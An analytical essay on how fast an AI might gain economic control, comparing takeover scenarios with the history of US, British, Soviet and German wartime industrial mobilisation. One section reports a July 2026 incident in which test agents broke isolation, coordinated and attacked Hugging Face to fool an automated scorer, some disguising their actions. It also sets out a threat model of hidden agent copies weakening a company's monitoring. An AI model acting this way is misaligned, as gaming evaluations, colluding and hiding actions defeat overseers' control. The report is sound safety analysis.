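Many such stories go straight from a clever design to a working weapon or factory. Critics reply that building things requires more than intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Much of the work on such projects is testing, making specialised equipment, and learning by doing.

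The critics have similar doubts about managing people. Successful conquerors and dictators have depended on followers who believed in them, and it isn't clear that an AI speaking through a screen could inspire the same loyalty. Governments could freeze the AI's accounts if it relied on bribes, and if it worked through a human front man, it would depend on him.

A very intelligent designer might need fewer experiments because it could choose the most informative ones, though nobody knows how many fewer. Historically, many people have ruled for years through someone else who held the official title, but some of them lost everything when that person stopped obeying them.

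A better answer to the objection about how an AI would find followers and equipment is that an AI in charge of a government programme could get them openly. It would acquire laboratories, test ranges and trained staff in the ordinary way, and its workers would need no motive beyond their wages. In *AI 2027*, large numbers of people who have lost their jobs move to the special zones for very high salaries and a share of the profits. But steel would still take as long to cool, and fatigue tests as long to run, so the practical steps still count against the scenario's dates, even if its order of events is plausible.

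### How quickly would people hand over control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole process would take decades. They separate the invention of a new AI method from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the changes in firms and laws that make them useful. Each stage can only go so fast. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and working practices to suit electric power. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because letting them learn by trial and error would have been unsafe.

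A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. After failures like this, careful institutions adopt AI slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI abilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they don't think it follows that AI will gain power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People can decide which systems an AI may access, and can keep doing so however capable it becomes.

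The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions, and a survey of lawyers in which AI use rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It added that the scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military, none of which has to wait for the average firm. In a survey of US government employees, 51% already used AI daily or several times a week.

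These figures don't contradict the ones about working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion counts as a user, but she hasn't given it any authority over the hospital. Neither set of numbers measures how often an AI can spend money or give orders that nobody will check, which matters most for economic control. A country could have a billion chatbot conversations a day and delegate very little in this way, or have few users and delegate a great deal, if those users were the president, the generals and the heads of the largest firms.

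The two sides disagree less about factories than they seem to. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers, especially to building robots and refitting plants, but expects AI to help overcome them. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* avoid some of the delay that electrification suffered, because many of the factories there are new and the government waives the usual rules. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it needs deeper study. This omission matters a lot here because an arms race persuades both governments to create the zones. Their strong case against a takeover that has to spread through ordinary business therefore hardly applies to one that begins with a frightened defence ministry.

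They disagree more deeply about whether control can last. The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and access limits are valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because they buy time. It compares using them against a much smarter AI to relying on a secure web connection for protection from a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still worry about their own staff's loyalty.

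In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said this reply mostly did not address their argument. They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in laws, organisations and physical access, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That is true, but an adviser can remove such a limit by persuading the person who maintains it. The special zones, for example, exist because officials waive their own rules.

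*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the dispute, reduces the slow view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in the loop and pay for other safety measures even when it is tempting not to. The choice seems to matter more for who runs the factories, since even a fairly ordinary system could run hundreds of steelworks if the owners stopped checking.

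### What AI agents did in July 2026

Shulman assumes that many separate AIs could coordinate without permission, as some did in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators study the episode on its premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

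*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them anyway. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others recruited volunteers, and some helped the group by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had disguised at least one of its actions, though only on a small scale.

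This is good evidence that AI agents can divide up work, keep a project going across many separate runs and act together against their instructions. In the argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that better isolation would have prevented this. The AI Futures Project could answer that a leading AI company had meant to isolate these agents and failed.

The July campaign is much weaker evidence about economic control. The agents targeted computer systems, and no factory or workforce took orders from them. OpenAI has also described a later intrusion into its own infrastructure, but that did not give the agents command of physical production either. Directing a steelworks would also require staying in control for much longer than the July campaign lasted. By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators that the investigators identified had stopped running, and activity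 against Hugging Face had dropped sharply, partly because the agents had learned little that helped them with the scorer.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the episode more alarming. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier. Cotra thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until the group controlled how the company built its next AIs.

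When a reader asked how this would lead to a takeover, another pointed out that the six-month forecast covered only the hidden group. For the later stages, Cotra imagines governments and militaries that have come to depend fully on the compromised systems. The hidden agents could manage the first stage alone, but governments would have chosen to depend on those systems.

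## How did wartime governments take command of their economies?

In 1939 the United States government had little say over what American factories made. By 1943 it decided who could buy steel, copper and aluminium, controlled most prices, and had stopped civilian car production. This redirection of a civilian economy to war production is usually called industrial mobilisation. The government already had the power to tax, pass laws and imprison people when it began, but it still needed about three years to get its system of control working.

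### Laws and money

The War Department had hoped to go much faster. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) describes four mobilisation plans that the department wrote between 1930 and 1939, under which a single powerful agency would coordinate the economy once war began. President Roosevelt rejected the last version in 1939 because he did not want to hand the economy to such an agency, or to face the political damage of imposing wartime controls in peacetime.

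In May 1940 President Roosevelt revived an advisory commission whose seven members had no leader and no power to give orders. Its successor in January 1941, the Office of Production Management, had two heads, one from General Motors and one from a garment workers' union. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* (1996), the office never controlled civilian production.

Congress granted legal powers in stages. A law of June 1940 let the government put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones, and amendments in 1941 and 1942 widened this power and added penalties. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Congress declared war with one dissenting vote and pledged "all of the resources of the country" to winning it. It also let Roosevelt move powers from one agency to another as he saw fit.

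Until then the government had mostly paid companies to cooperate. Under a cost-plus contract, it paid whatever a job cost and added a profit, so a company that had never made a tank could learn how without risking a loss. But this gave companies little reason to save money. In the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the planner Fred Searls blames such contracts for much inefficient use of labour.

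It was harder to persuade companies to build new factories. A tax rule let firms write off the cost of a munitions plant over five years, but steel companies still hesitated because they had been running at 20% of capacity a few years earlier and expected the Depression to return after the war. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the government offered them attractive incentives, and that steel capacity had grown by nearly 15% by the time of Pearl Harbor. The government also paid for factories itself, including the Willow Run bomber plant that Ford operated, and after Pearl Harbor it financed most new ones.

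Officials also used priority ratings, which cost nothing. From the summer of 1940 they attached these ratings to military orders, and a supplier had to fill a higher-rated order before a lower-rated one. This gave officials some command over firms that had no government contract.

### The War Production Board

In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board and gave all its powers to Donald Nelson, a former executive at the retailer Sears. The other members only advised him. Nelson could make any producer accept war orders and requisition any property the war effort needed. The Board issued about 350 orders limiting or forbidding the manufacture of particular goods, and about 400 more banning scarce materials from particular uses, such as chrome on baby carriages.

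One such order, which the Federal Register printed at the end of 1942, cites an act of Congress, two amendments and several executive orders as its authority. It warns that a violator may lose the right to buy or use controlled materials. That could force a manufacturer to close, so the Board rarely needed to send anyone to a factory to enforce its orders.

The car industry was the most valuable one to convert to military production. No carmaker had produced military equipment before 1939, and in 1941 the companies were still focused on selling to civilians. They accepted a 20% cut in output that year. When Leon Henderson, the official in charge of prices and civilian supply, ordered further cuts in July, the industrialists at the Office of Production Management objected that the decision was theirs to make. Roosevelt settled the dispute in August by giving them Henderson's powers over civilian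 supply. On the day of Pearl Harbor, Nelson and other officials agreed that converting the whole industry was the "first and biggest item" on their agenda, and the last civilian cars left the assembly lines in February 1942.

Henderson thought the government could not rely on higher prices to free factories for war production. Time's *ECONOMIC FRONT* gives his argument that making cars expensive enough to free a fifth of the industry's capacity would also have raised used-car prices and replacement costs, hurting people with little money. His office could only use persuasion to hold prices down until January 1942, when Congress gave it legal powers. In October 1942 Congress also let the president stabilise wages and prices generally. The government rationed petrol nationwide from late 1942, and shoes, meat and processed food from spring 1943.

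Outright seizure was uncommon. The US government took over several dozen plants and firms during the war, mostly because of labour disputes. In June 1941 Roosevelt sent troops to a North American Aviation factory in California where a strike had stopped work on military aircraft. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied the War Labor Board.

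The Board seriously weakened itself by leaving the Army and Navy to place their own contracts. Nelson thought that building a new purchasing organisation would slow production. Congress had meanwhile removed almost all limits on what the two services could spend. In the first half of 1942, they and the other purchasing agencies ordered more than $100 billion of goods and construction, more than the entire American economy had produced in its best previous year.

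### Why priorities failed

Priority ratings ran from A-1 at the top through the Bs and Cs, and an official who gave a contract an A-1 could never be blamed for delaying it. Contractors could extend their rating to anything they thought the job required. Soon almost everything was A-1. Officials split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, then added AA and AAA above it. By June 1942 Washington was receiving as many as 130,000 applications for ratings in a week. *Defensive War*, part of the government's 1946 official history, calls a rating by this stage a "hunting license".

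To see the problem, suppose the mills can make 1,000 tons of steel this quarter. The Army wants 30 tanks at 20 tons each, the Navy wants one escort ship that takes 500 tons, and the railways want six locomotives at 50 tons each. These orders total 1,400 tons. The tanks and the ship are rated A-1, the locomotives are rated A-2, and the Army's order reaches the mills first.

| | Steel wanted | Steel under priorities | Result | Steel under allotment | Result |
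|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 600 tons | 600 tons | 30 tanks | 400 tons | 20 tanks |
| Navy | 500 tons | 400 tons | An unfinished ship | 500 tons | 1 ship |
| Railways | 300 tons | 0 tons | Nothing | 100 tons | 2 locomotives |

Under a priority system, 400 tons of the Navy's steel for an unbuilt ship sits unused in a shipyard, and there are no new locomotives to haul the tanks. Raising the ship's priority rating to AA would get it built, but then the Army would ask for AA too.

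Under allotment, a committee divides up the 1,000 tons of steel that exist. The Army gets 400 tons and gives its tank builder a numbered ration for that amount. The builder keeps 300 tons' worth and passes the rest to the firm that makes the turrets. The mills accept no order without a ration number, so orders can't exceed supply. If it turns out there's only enough copper for 15 tanks, the committee can take back 100 tons of the Army's steel and build two more locomotives.

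The allotment column shows roughly how the Controlled Materials Plan worked. The Board first tried a more ambitious system, in which it made thousands of metalworking plants report their orders, stocks and needs from mid-1942, and then told each one what it could buy. But many makers of small parts did not know which weapons their parts went into, and critics pointed out that a lost form could close a factory making a vital piece of a bombsight.

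Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, designed the simpler replacement. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that whoever controlled those three could steer nearly everything else. The Board divided each metal among "claimant agencies" such as the Army, the Navy and the office for civilian supply, and each agency divided its share among contractors. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Board announced the plan in November 1942, but it did not take full effect until July 1943, partly because Eberstadt had trouble finding enough people who understood materials control.

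*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that the plan came too late to deserve the credit most histories give it for the mobilisation, since munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. In that first compulsory quarter, the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. The paper argues that the market did much of the coordinating, and compares the mobilisation to the gold rush of 1849. If this is right, the government's spending did more than its commands. The dates are hard to dispute, but steel may have been easier to get in 1943 partly because planners had forced the military to cut its programme the previous autumn.

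### Were the targets possible?

In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks within the year. The Board's Planning Committee had to work out whether the country could make them. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, and its chief economist, Simon Kuznets, had produced the government's first estimates of national income, and they used the same methods to estimate how much of the economy's output could go to war. One estimate the committee considered in February was that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943, but the schedules for 1942 already came to $47 billion.

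The economists argued that setting production targets too high would do harm, because factories would not all fall short by the same amount. Some would finish the easy parts quickly and use up metal needed for the difficult ones, leaving the Army with tanks that had no tracks. By autumn this was happening. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships.

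General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, rejected the findings. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, he also wanted the Board to suppress them. He had some reason to distrust the economists, since industry produced about 10% more in 1942 than they had thought possible. But output was still far below what the services wanted, and Somervell admitted that the year's programme would probably finish three months late.

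In October Kuznets put the limit for 1943 at $75 billion, against objectives of $97 billion that included work left over from 1942. Other accounts put the original demand at $110 billion or $115 billion. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies accounted for $49 billion of the objectives, so without cuts to those, everything else had to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. Kuznets also suggested that the generals could save face by keeping the targets and postponing deliveries by three months.

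On 13 October the Board resolved that the programme could not be achieved. Nelson then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to revise it. He had the formal power to take over all military purchasing, but he let the generals help choose the cuts. In November, eight months after the Planning Committee first raised the alarm, the Army reduced its supply programme for 1942 to $31 billion, half the figure it had started with in February.

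During those months, shortages briefly closed scores of production lines. Army officials proposed putting the Board under the Joint Chiefs, but Roosevelt refused. He remained the only person who could settle disputes between agencies until May 1943, when he created the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice. The advisory commission had first met three years earlier.

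### Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany

On 22 May 1940, with German troops approaching the Channel ports, Britain's Parliament took a single day to pass a law that let the government direct people and property as the war required. But Britain had already been at war for eight months. An act of 1939 already let ministers govern much of the economy by regulation, and since 1936 the government had been paying for reserve aircraft factories that car companies would manage.

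The government also had much consent. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, had led the country's largest trade union. He could order workers into particular jobs, but at first he used that power sparingly and relied on persuasion. The administrative system took longer to build than the law had taken to pass. By September 1942 it worked well enough for a visiting American committee to recommend copying Britain's method of allocating steel. British advisers flew to Washington to help design the Controlled Materials Plan.

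When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, the Soviet state had owned nearly all industry for more than a decade, so it had no private owners to persuade. A central planning agency already set factories' targets, and workers had needed permission to leave their jobs since June 1940. Within two days of the invasion the government set up a council to move factories east, and within eight days it gave supreme authority to a five-man State Defence Committee under Stalin. By the end of November the railways had carried about 1,500 factories to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia.

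The government had much less control over the result. Some machines arrived without the people who knew how to operate them, and others sat beside the tracks. Output fell sharply in late 1941. For much of 1942, urgent orders for weapons overrode any balanced plan, while coal, steel and electricity fell behind. It is hard to say how much of the effort was voluntary, because the penalties for disobedience were severe and millions of people also wanted to stop an invader who was killing their neighbours.

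Germany should have benefited from starting early, but several agencies competed for control of its war production. Hermann Göring had directed a Four Year Plan for rearmament since 1936, and the government had rationed steel since 1937. Firms stayed in private hands, and most accepted military orders willingly because the orders paid well. But the army's economic staff, the economics ministry, Göring's office and, from March 1940, a new munitions ministry all claimed authority over the same factories. Priority ratings inflated in Germany too, and officials added special grades above the top one.

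Albert Speer took over Germany's munitions ministry in February 1942, and two months later he gained a central board to divide up raw materials. Aircraft production stayed outside his ministry until 1944. Another official, Fritz Sauckel, controlled labour and forced millions of people from occupied countries to work in Germany. Although Hitler could overrule anyone, Germany had been at war for nearly five years before one ministry ran the production of all its main weapons.

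Divided authority slowed Germany, but its officials still recognised one state and one leader who could settle their disputes. The other three governments had the same advantage. Each government also had a legal system that determined whose orders factory managers had to follow, and thousands of civil servants, soldiers and managers who carried those orders out. The War Production Board alone grew to about 20,000 staff. An AI would have to obtain comparable authority.

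Most citizens also accepted the aim, at least enough to keep working. In the United States, public support made much stricter controls possible. In August 1941 Roosevelt was still settling an argument over which agency could limit car production. Six months later the government stopped it completely. The president, the factories and many of the officials were the same, but Pearl Harbor had changed what Congress and the public would accept.

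## How fast did war production rise, and what set the pace?

The American aircraft industry was tiny before the war. In 1937 it made about 3,100 aircraft, most of them small private planes, and aircraft sales were worth about a quarter as much as can sales. By 1944 it was producing 64 times the weight of aircraft it had made in 1939. American factories built about 300,000 aircraft in five years.

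A 64-fold rise from 1939 to 1944 is six doublings, an average of one every ten months, or growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Employment in the factories that built airframes (aircraft without their engines and equipment) rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943. AI forecasters have since used figures like these to estimate how quickly robots could multiply.

Growth was very uneven. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, estimates that factories had finished only about 25,000 of these aircraft, or one in twelve, by the time of Pearl Harbor. They made about 48,000 in 1942, or 4,000 a month, and then roughly 7,000 a month until the summer of 1945. Tank production was even more uneven, according to Wanek's figures.

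| Year | Tanks produced | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | |
| 1941 | 4,052 | 12 times as many |
| 1942 | 24,997 | 6 times as many |
| 1943 | 29,497 | 1.2 times as many |

In 1943 the factories could have made 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the Army wanted fewer. Four of the sixteen tank plants had closed by the end of the year. If production had kept growing at its 1942 rate, it would have reached about 150,000 tanks in 1943.

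The whole economy grew much more slowly than these two industries. American manufacturing output roughly tripled between 1938, a recession year, and 1943, or about 25% growth a year. Aircraft makers could grow so much faster because they started small and could draw workers, metal and machinery from other industries, which an entire economy can't do.

### Willow Run

In December 1940 the government asked Ford to build 1,200 B-24 bombers, which were designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Ford began building the Willow Run plant in April 1941 on farmland near Ypsilanti, Michigan. *A Historical Perspective* (Weber, 2001) reports that the main building went up in five months and had more than 2.5 million square feet of floor. The assembly line was a mile long, with a right-angle bend that supposedly kept the plant out of a neighbouring county with higher taxes. Ford brought managers and methods from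 its car business, but it built the plant from scratch rather than converting a car factory.

The first bomber left the line on 1 October 1942, and by the end of December the plant had assembled only 56. Ford's methods depended on making the same thing repeatedly, and the B-24 was badly suited to that. Drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and some contradicted each other. Ford replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Wanek counts 372 modifications to the initial design, which took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Changes to the nose gun turret took roughly another 260,000 hours in 1943.

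Critics called Willow Run "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war production, visited the plant in April 1942 and again in February 1943. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford's managers explained the trouble that design changes caused, but Truman wanted finished bombers. At one point the government considered taking over the factory.

Ford eventually adapted to the design changes by building a fixed number of bombers to one design while it prepared the tools for the next. It also replaced some riveted parts with castings, and shaped the aluminium with hard steel dies instead of the softer ones that aircraft makers preferred. Weber reports that the time to produce a wing fell from 13 days to one hour. In April 1944 the plant made 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. That was 40 months after the government's request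 and 18 months after the first bomber.

Ford had learned to make B-24s extremely fast at Willow Run, and by September 1944 it was planning to make 650 a month. But the government drastically cut its order because the war was shifting towards Japan, which called for the more advanced B-29, and other factories built those. Willow Run finished with 6,792 complete B-24s and 1,893 kits of parts for other plants to assemble.

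### Converting a car factory

Much of the car industry's war work also took place in new buildings. Wanek reports that, as of October 1941, car companies had scheduled 62% of their defence work for new government-funded plants and 38% for converted ones. Converted factories were best at making things that resembled cars, such as trucks and jeeps. Estimates of the share of the industry's existing plant that could be converted ranged from 15% to 50%, with the carmakers' own at the low end.

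A Senate committee noted that the companies became more optimistic about conversion once they could no longer make cars. Wanek found no direct evidence that the companies had deliberately misled anyone, but they had a motive to. The 62% therefore reflects both what the carmakers' buildings could do and how much the carmakers wanted to keep selling cars.

The General Motors plant at Linden, New Jersey, did make the switch. In peacetime it could assemble more than 18,000 cars a month. In January 1942 General Motors put it into a new division, Eastern Aircraft, with four other plants that had made car bodies, batteries and hardware such as door handles. *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII* recounts that thousands of employees learned about their new employer from the newspaper. Linden was to build the Wildcat, a Navy fighter that the aircraft company Grumman had designed and was already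 making.

General Motors kept the building but had to raise the roof by 26 feet to fit overhead cranes. *The Wilder Wildcat* (Johnsen, 2020) describes how the company stripped out the car-making machinery and built a runway and hangar nearby. General Motors managers worked on Grumman's assembly line and then redrew the blueprints, because Grumman had relied on skilled workers to interpret them. The Navy sent the Linden plant a Wildcat held together with temporary fasteners so that workers could practise taking it apart and putting it back together.

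Some of the old equipment and knowledge was still useful. The division's engineers knew how to run conveyors and paint shops, and machines that had bent trim for cars could bend the long metal strips that stiffen an aircraft's skin. But the draft had taken much of the workforce, and the usual suppliers of aircraft parts were already busy.

The first Linden Wildcat, built essentially by hand, flew on 31 August 1942, about seven months after the division began. The plant delivered only 23 fighters by the end of the year, which was still well ahead of schedule. Output in December 1943 was about fifteen times that of January, and Linden eventually made more than 5,500 fighters.

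A sister plant at Trenton built the Avenger, a larger torpedo bomber. On its first flight, the pilot switched to a reserve tank and got no fuel because someone had installed the valve backward. He glided back to the airport. A car with the same fault would have stopped at the side of the road, and the division had to train thousands of former car workers to think about that difference.

Linden produced its first aircraft much sooner than Willow Run did, but it was building a small fighter already in production elsewhere, a much easier job than Willow Run's 30-ton bomber. Converting an existing plant saved some construction time, but it didn't save the time needed to learn the work, and it often provided little of the machinery needed. When Ford set up a line for aircraft engines at its main car plant, its existing tools met only about 10% of the need.

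Plants that made parts could change more gradually. The original label on a press photograph, Detroit Public Library's *Workers operating multiple drill, General Motors, Rochester Products Division plant*, gives a year for one factory's complete changeover to defence work, without a general stoppage or major layoffs. (General Motors had every reason to describe the change as smooth.)

### What slowed the factories down?

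The main bottleneck changed as the war went on. At first it was a shortage of factories and machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. Wanek reports that in 1940 about 200 small firms, averaging fewer than 100 employees, supplied most of the machine tools that American industry used. Many were afraid to expand because they might go bankrupt when the military orders stopped. Delivery took six to twelve months, and manufacturers often didn't order tools until they needed them. Some companies hoarded tools that other plants were waiting for.

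The government responded by ordering machine tools in advance and keeping a pool of them for contractors. Its orders rose from $235 million in May 1941 to a peak of about $1.4 billion in 1942. Even so, in late 1943 Chrysler's aircraft engine plant in Chicago had only three-quarters of the roughly 7,000 tools it needed. Such a shortage is especially a problem for an industry trying to expand itself, because machine tools are needed to make more of them.

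As more factories opened, they ran short of materials. The country more than quadrupled its capacity to make aluminium between 1940 and 1943. In November 1942 more than 10,000 tanks were late because there were not enough steel tracks. The new system for allotting metals was meant to prevent such mismatches. Engineers could avoid some shortages by changing designs. The Army, for example, reduced the scarce alloys in many tank parts without weakening the armour much.

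Rubber was harder to replace. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes it as the one strategic material for which the United States had effectively no domestic source, and by April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all the natural supply. Chemists already knew how to make a good substitute, but the United States still had to build the plants. The government chose a synthetic rubber that German scientists had developed in the late 1920s and an American oil company had licensed (Rockoff 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*).

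Labour later became the scarcest resource. The armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945, and kept taking workers the factories had just trained. Aircraft companies were reluctant to hire women at first, but women eventually made up about 40% of their workforce. Few of the new workers, male or female, had ever built an aircraft, so engineers divided the work into simple steps and redesigned the tools. For instance, a rivet gun with a counterweight let one person do a job that had needed two.

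Some jobs were hard to simplify. One Ford engine plant with about 15,500 workers needed 3,000 inspectors. Good managers were also scarce. The five largest aircraft companies averaged 1,400 employees in 1935 and 100,000 in 1943, and many managers who had done well in a small factory failed in a very large one.

A factory in the countryside also needed somewhere for its workers to live. Willow Run employed 42,000 people at its height, so the project came to include housing, a hospital and a large kitchen, and buses brought in other workers. Builders put up the main hall quickly, but creating a working factory there took longer.

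The military also had to keep changing its aircraft designs, because combat kept exposing faults and the enemy kept improving its own aircraft. It sent finished aircraft to 20 modification centres, some of them little more than open ground with tarpaulins over the cockpits. Workers at these centres did between a quarter and a half of all the labour that went into building military aircraft. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

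Learning to build aircraft efficiently also took time. Boeing cut the labour needed to assemble a B-17 bomber from more than 140,000 hours in 1941 to fewer than 20,000 in 1944. Most wartime models took two or three years to get from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all then took more than a year to reach the five-hundredth. As a result, nearly all the aircraft that the United States made in large numbers were ones that engineers had begun designing before June 1940.

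Better management could have shortened some of these delays by producing accurate drawings sooner, ordering tools earlier, and matching the number of tank tracks to the number of tanks. It would have helped less when a manufacturer was waiting for a smelter or rubber plant that had not been built yet. It could have sped up some of the learning, which involved both working out better methods and training thousands of people to use them. It is therefore hard to say how much faster an ideal planner could have raised production. It could surely have saved some time, but plants would still have had to be built and workers trained.

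### Early orders and idle workers

Historians disagree about how far the United States had mobilised before it entered the war. Field thinks people greatly overestimate this mobilisation. By December 1941 the government had spent barely 5% of what it would spend on defence, in real terms, from 1940 to the end of the war, and it was rationing little except machine tools.

Those figures fairly measure what factories had delivered, but they understate how much preparation had taken place. At the time of Pearl Harbor, Willow Run had not delivered any bombers, although Ford had been building the plant since April. Chrysler's new tank factory in Detroit, which the government had begun in September 1940, had been open for months. The large increase in output in 1942 depended on projects like these.

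Foreign governments had started even earlier. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed, a contract worth several times the company's annual revenue. By 1940 Britain and France had together ordered more than 6,000 American aircraft and invested $72 million in American aircraft factories. By one estimate, this investment brought the industry's expansion forward by a year. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, but the US government ordered only 343 in the next 100 days, while Congress argued about taxes and profits.

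Measuring the buildup from Pearl Harbor makes it look impressively fast but leaves out some of the slowest work. Measuring from 1938 would make it look too slow, because hardly anyone was in a hurry for the first two years. The summer of 1940 is probably the fairest starting point, and Willow Run's best month came almost four years after that.

The country also had many unemployed workers. Rockoff puts unemployment at 10.9% in May 1940 and 1.5% in August 1945. Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* makes the standard point that war spending closed the gap between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. This helps explain how Americans could make so many weapons without becoming much poorer. Rockoff estimates that people consumed more in every year of the war than in 1940, though rationing and price controls make the comparison unreliable.

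The armed forces took more people than had been unemployed in 1940, so factories also had to recruit people who had not been looking for work and draw others from civilian industries. Still, the pool of unemployed workers made the first stage much easier. A government that tried this with nearly everyone already employed would have to take more from consumers or accept slower growth.

### Did the factories become more efficient?

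The fall in hours per bomber has encouraged many people to think of the war as a triumph of productivity. Field argues that American manufacturing actually became less efficient. The measure here is total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to make it, where capital means things like buildings and machines. Field calculates it as follows:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

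Between 1941 and 1948, capital in manufacturing grew by 6.75% a year, so output had to grow by about 2% a year just to keep up with the new plant and machinery. Output growth fell 1.4 percentage points a year short of what was needed to match the growth in capital and labour together, which means that productivity fell. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) reports a steeper fall during the war itself, of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, which over four years would leave manufacturing nearly a fifth less efficient.

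Field's main explanation is that the war forced companies to switch from products they were good at making to products they had never made. Rockoff, who finds the case persuasive, cites Ford's replacement of the Model T with the Model A, when its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 and then recovered. Much of American industry went through something similar during the war, along with shortages, hoarding and interrupted production.

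This is compatible with Boeing's success. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at falling cost, then retools to build B-29s, which are very expensive at first and then get cheaper too. Costs would be falling at almost any moment, yet the factories might be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning.

The argument is difficult to settle because nobody knows how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24 and could fly further with a heavier load. Suppose a factory switches from making 300 B-24s to making 100 B-29s with the same labour and machinery. Its productivity is unchanged if a B-29 is worth three B-24s, but has fallen by a third if a B-29 is worth only two. Consumers never chose between the two planes, so there are no market prices to show their relative value.

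Official wartime statistics don't help much in measuring productivity. The government's economists assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944 officials calculated more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production by multiplying hours worked by mostly optimistic guesses about productivity, so using the index to prove that productivity rose would be circular. Field puts more weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, when the economy was mostly making civilian goods, but acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

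There is also good evidence that individual factories improved. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning By Necessity*, observes that most earlier research showed only that plants with more orders were more productive, possibly because the military gave its orders to the best plants. In the published version, Ilzetzki (2024) addresses this problem by using changes in military demand for types of aircraft with different roles in the war. Larger orders did make production lines more productive, mainly in plants already short of capacity. Those plants improved their methods, gave more work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism.

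Ilzetzki's result and Field's can both be right, because Ilzetzki's concerns aircraft production lines and Field's concerns all of manufacturing, including the disruption of changing products. Neither changes the number of aircraft built. If Field is right, the country produced weapons quickly mainly by using far more people and machines and tolerating a great deal of waste. Pressure can force a factory to find better methods, but the war is weak evidence that pressure makes a whole economy more efficient.

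### Speer's "armaments miracle"

By the middle of 1944, a little over two years after Albert Speer took over the munitions ministry, German arms production had roughly tripled despite Allied bombing. The usual account credits Speer with reorganising a wasteful system, which would make Germany a clearer case of one manager making the difference. Some historians used to think output had been low before Speer because Germany had planned for short wars and deliberately held back. Others thought it had tried hard from the start but organised the work badly.

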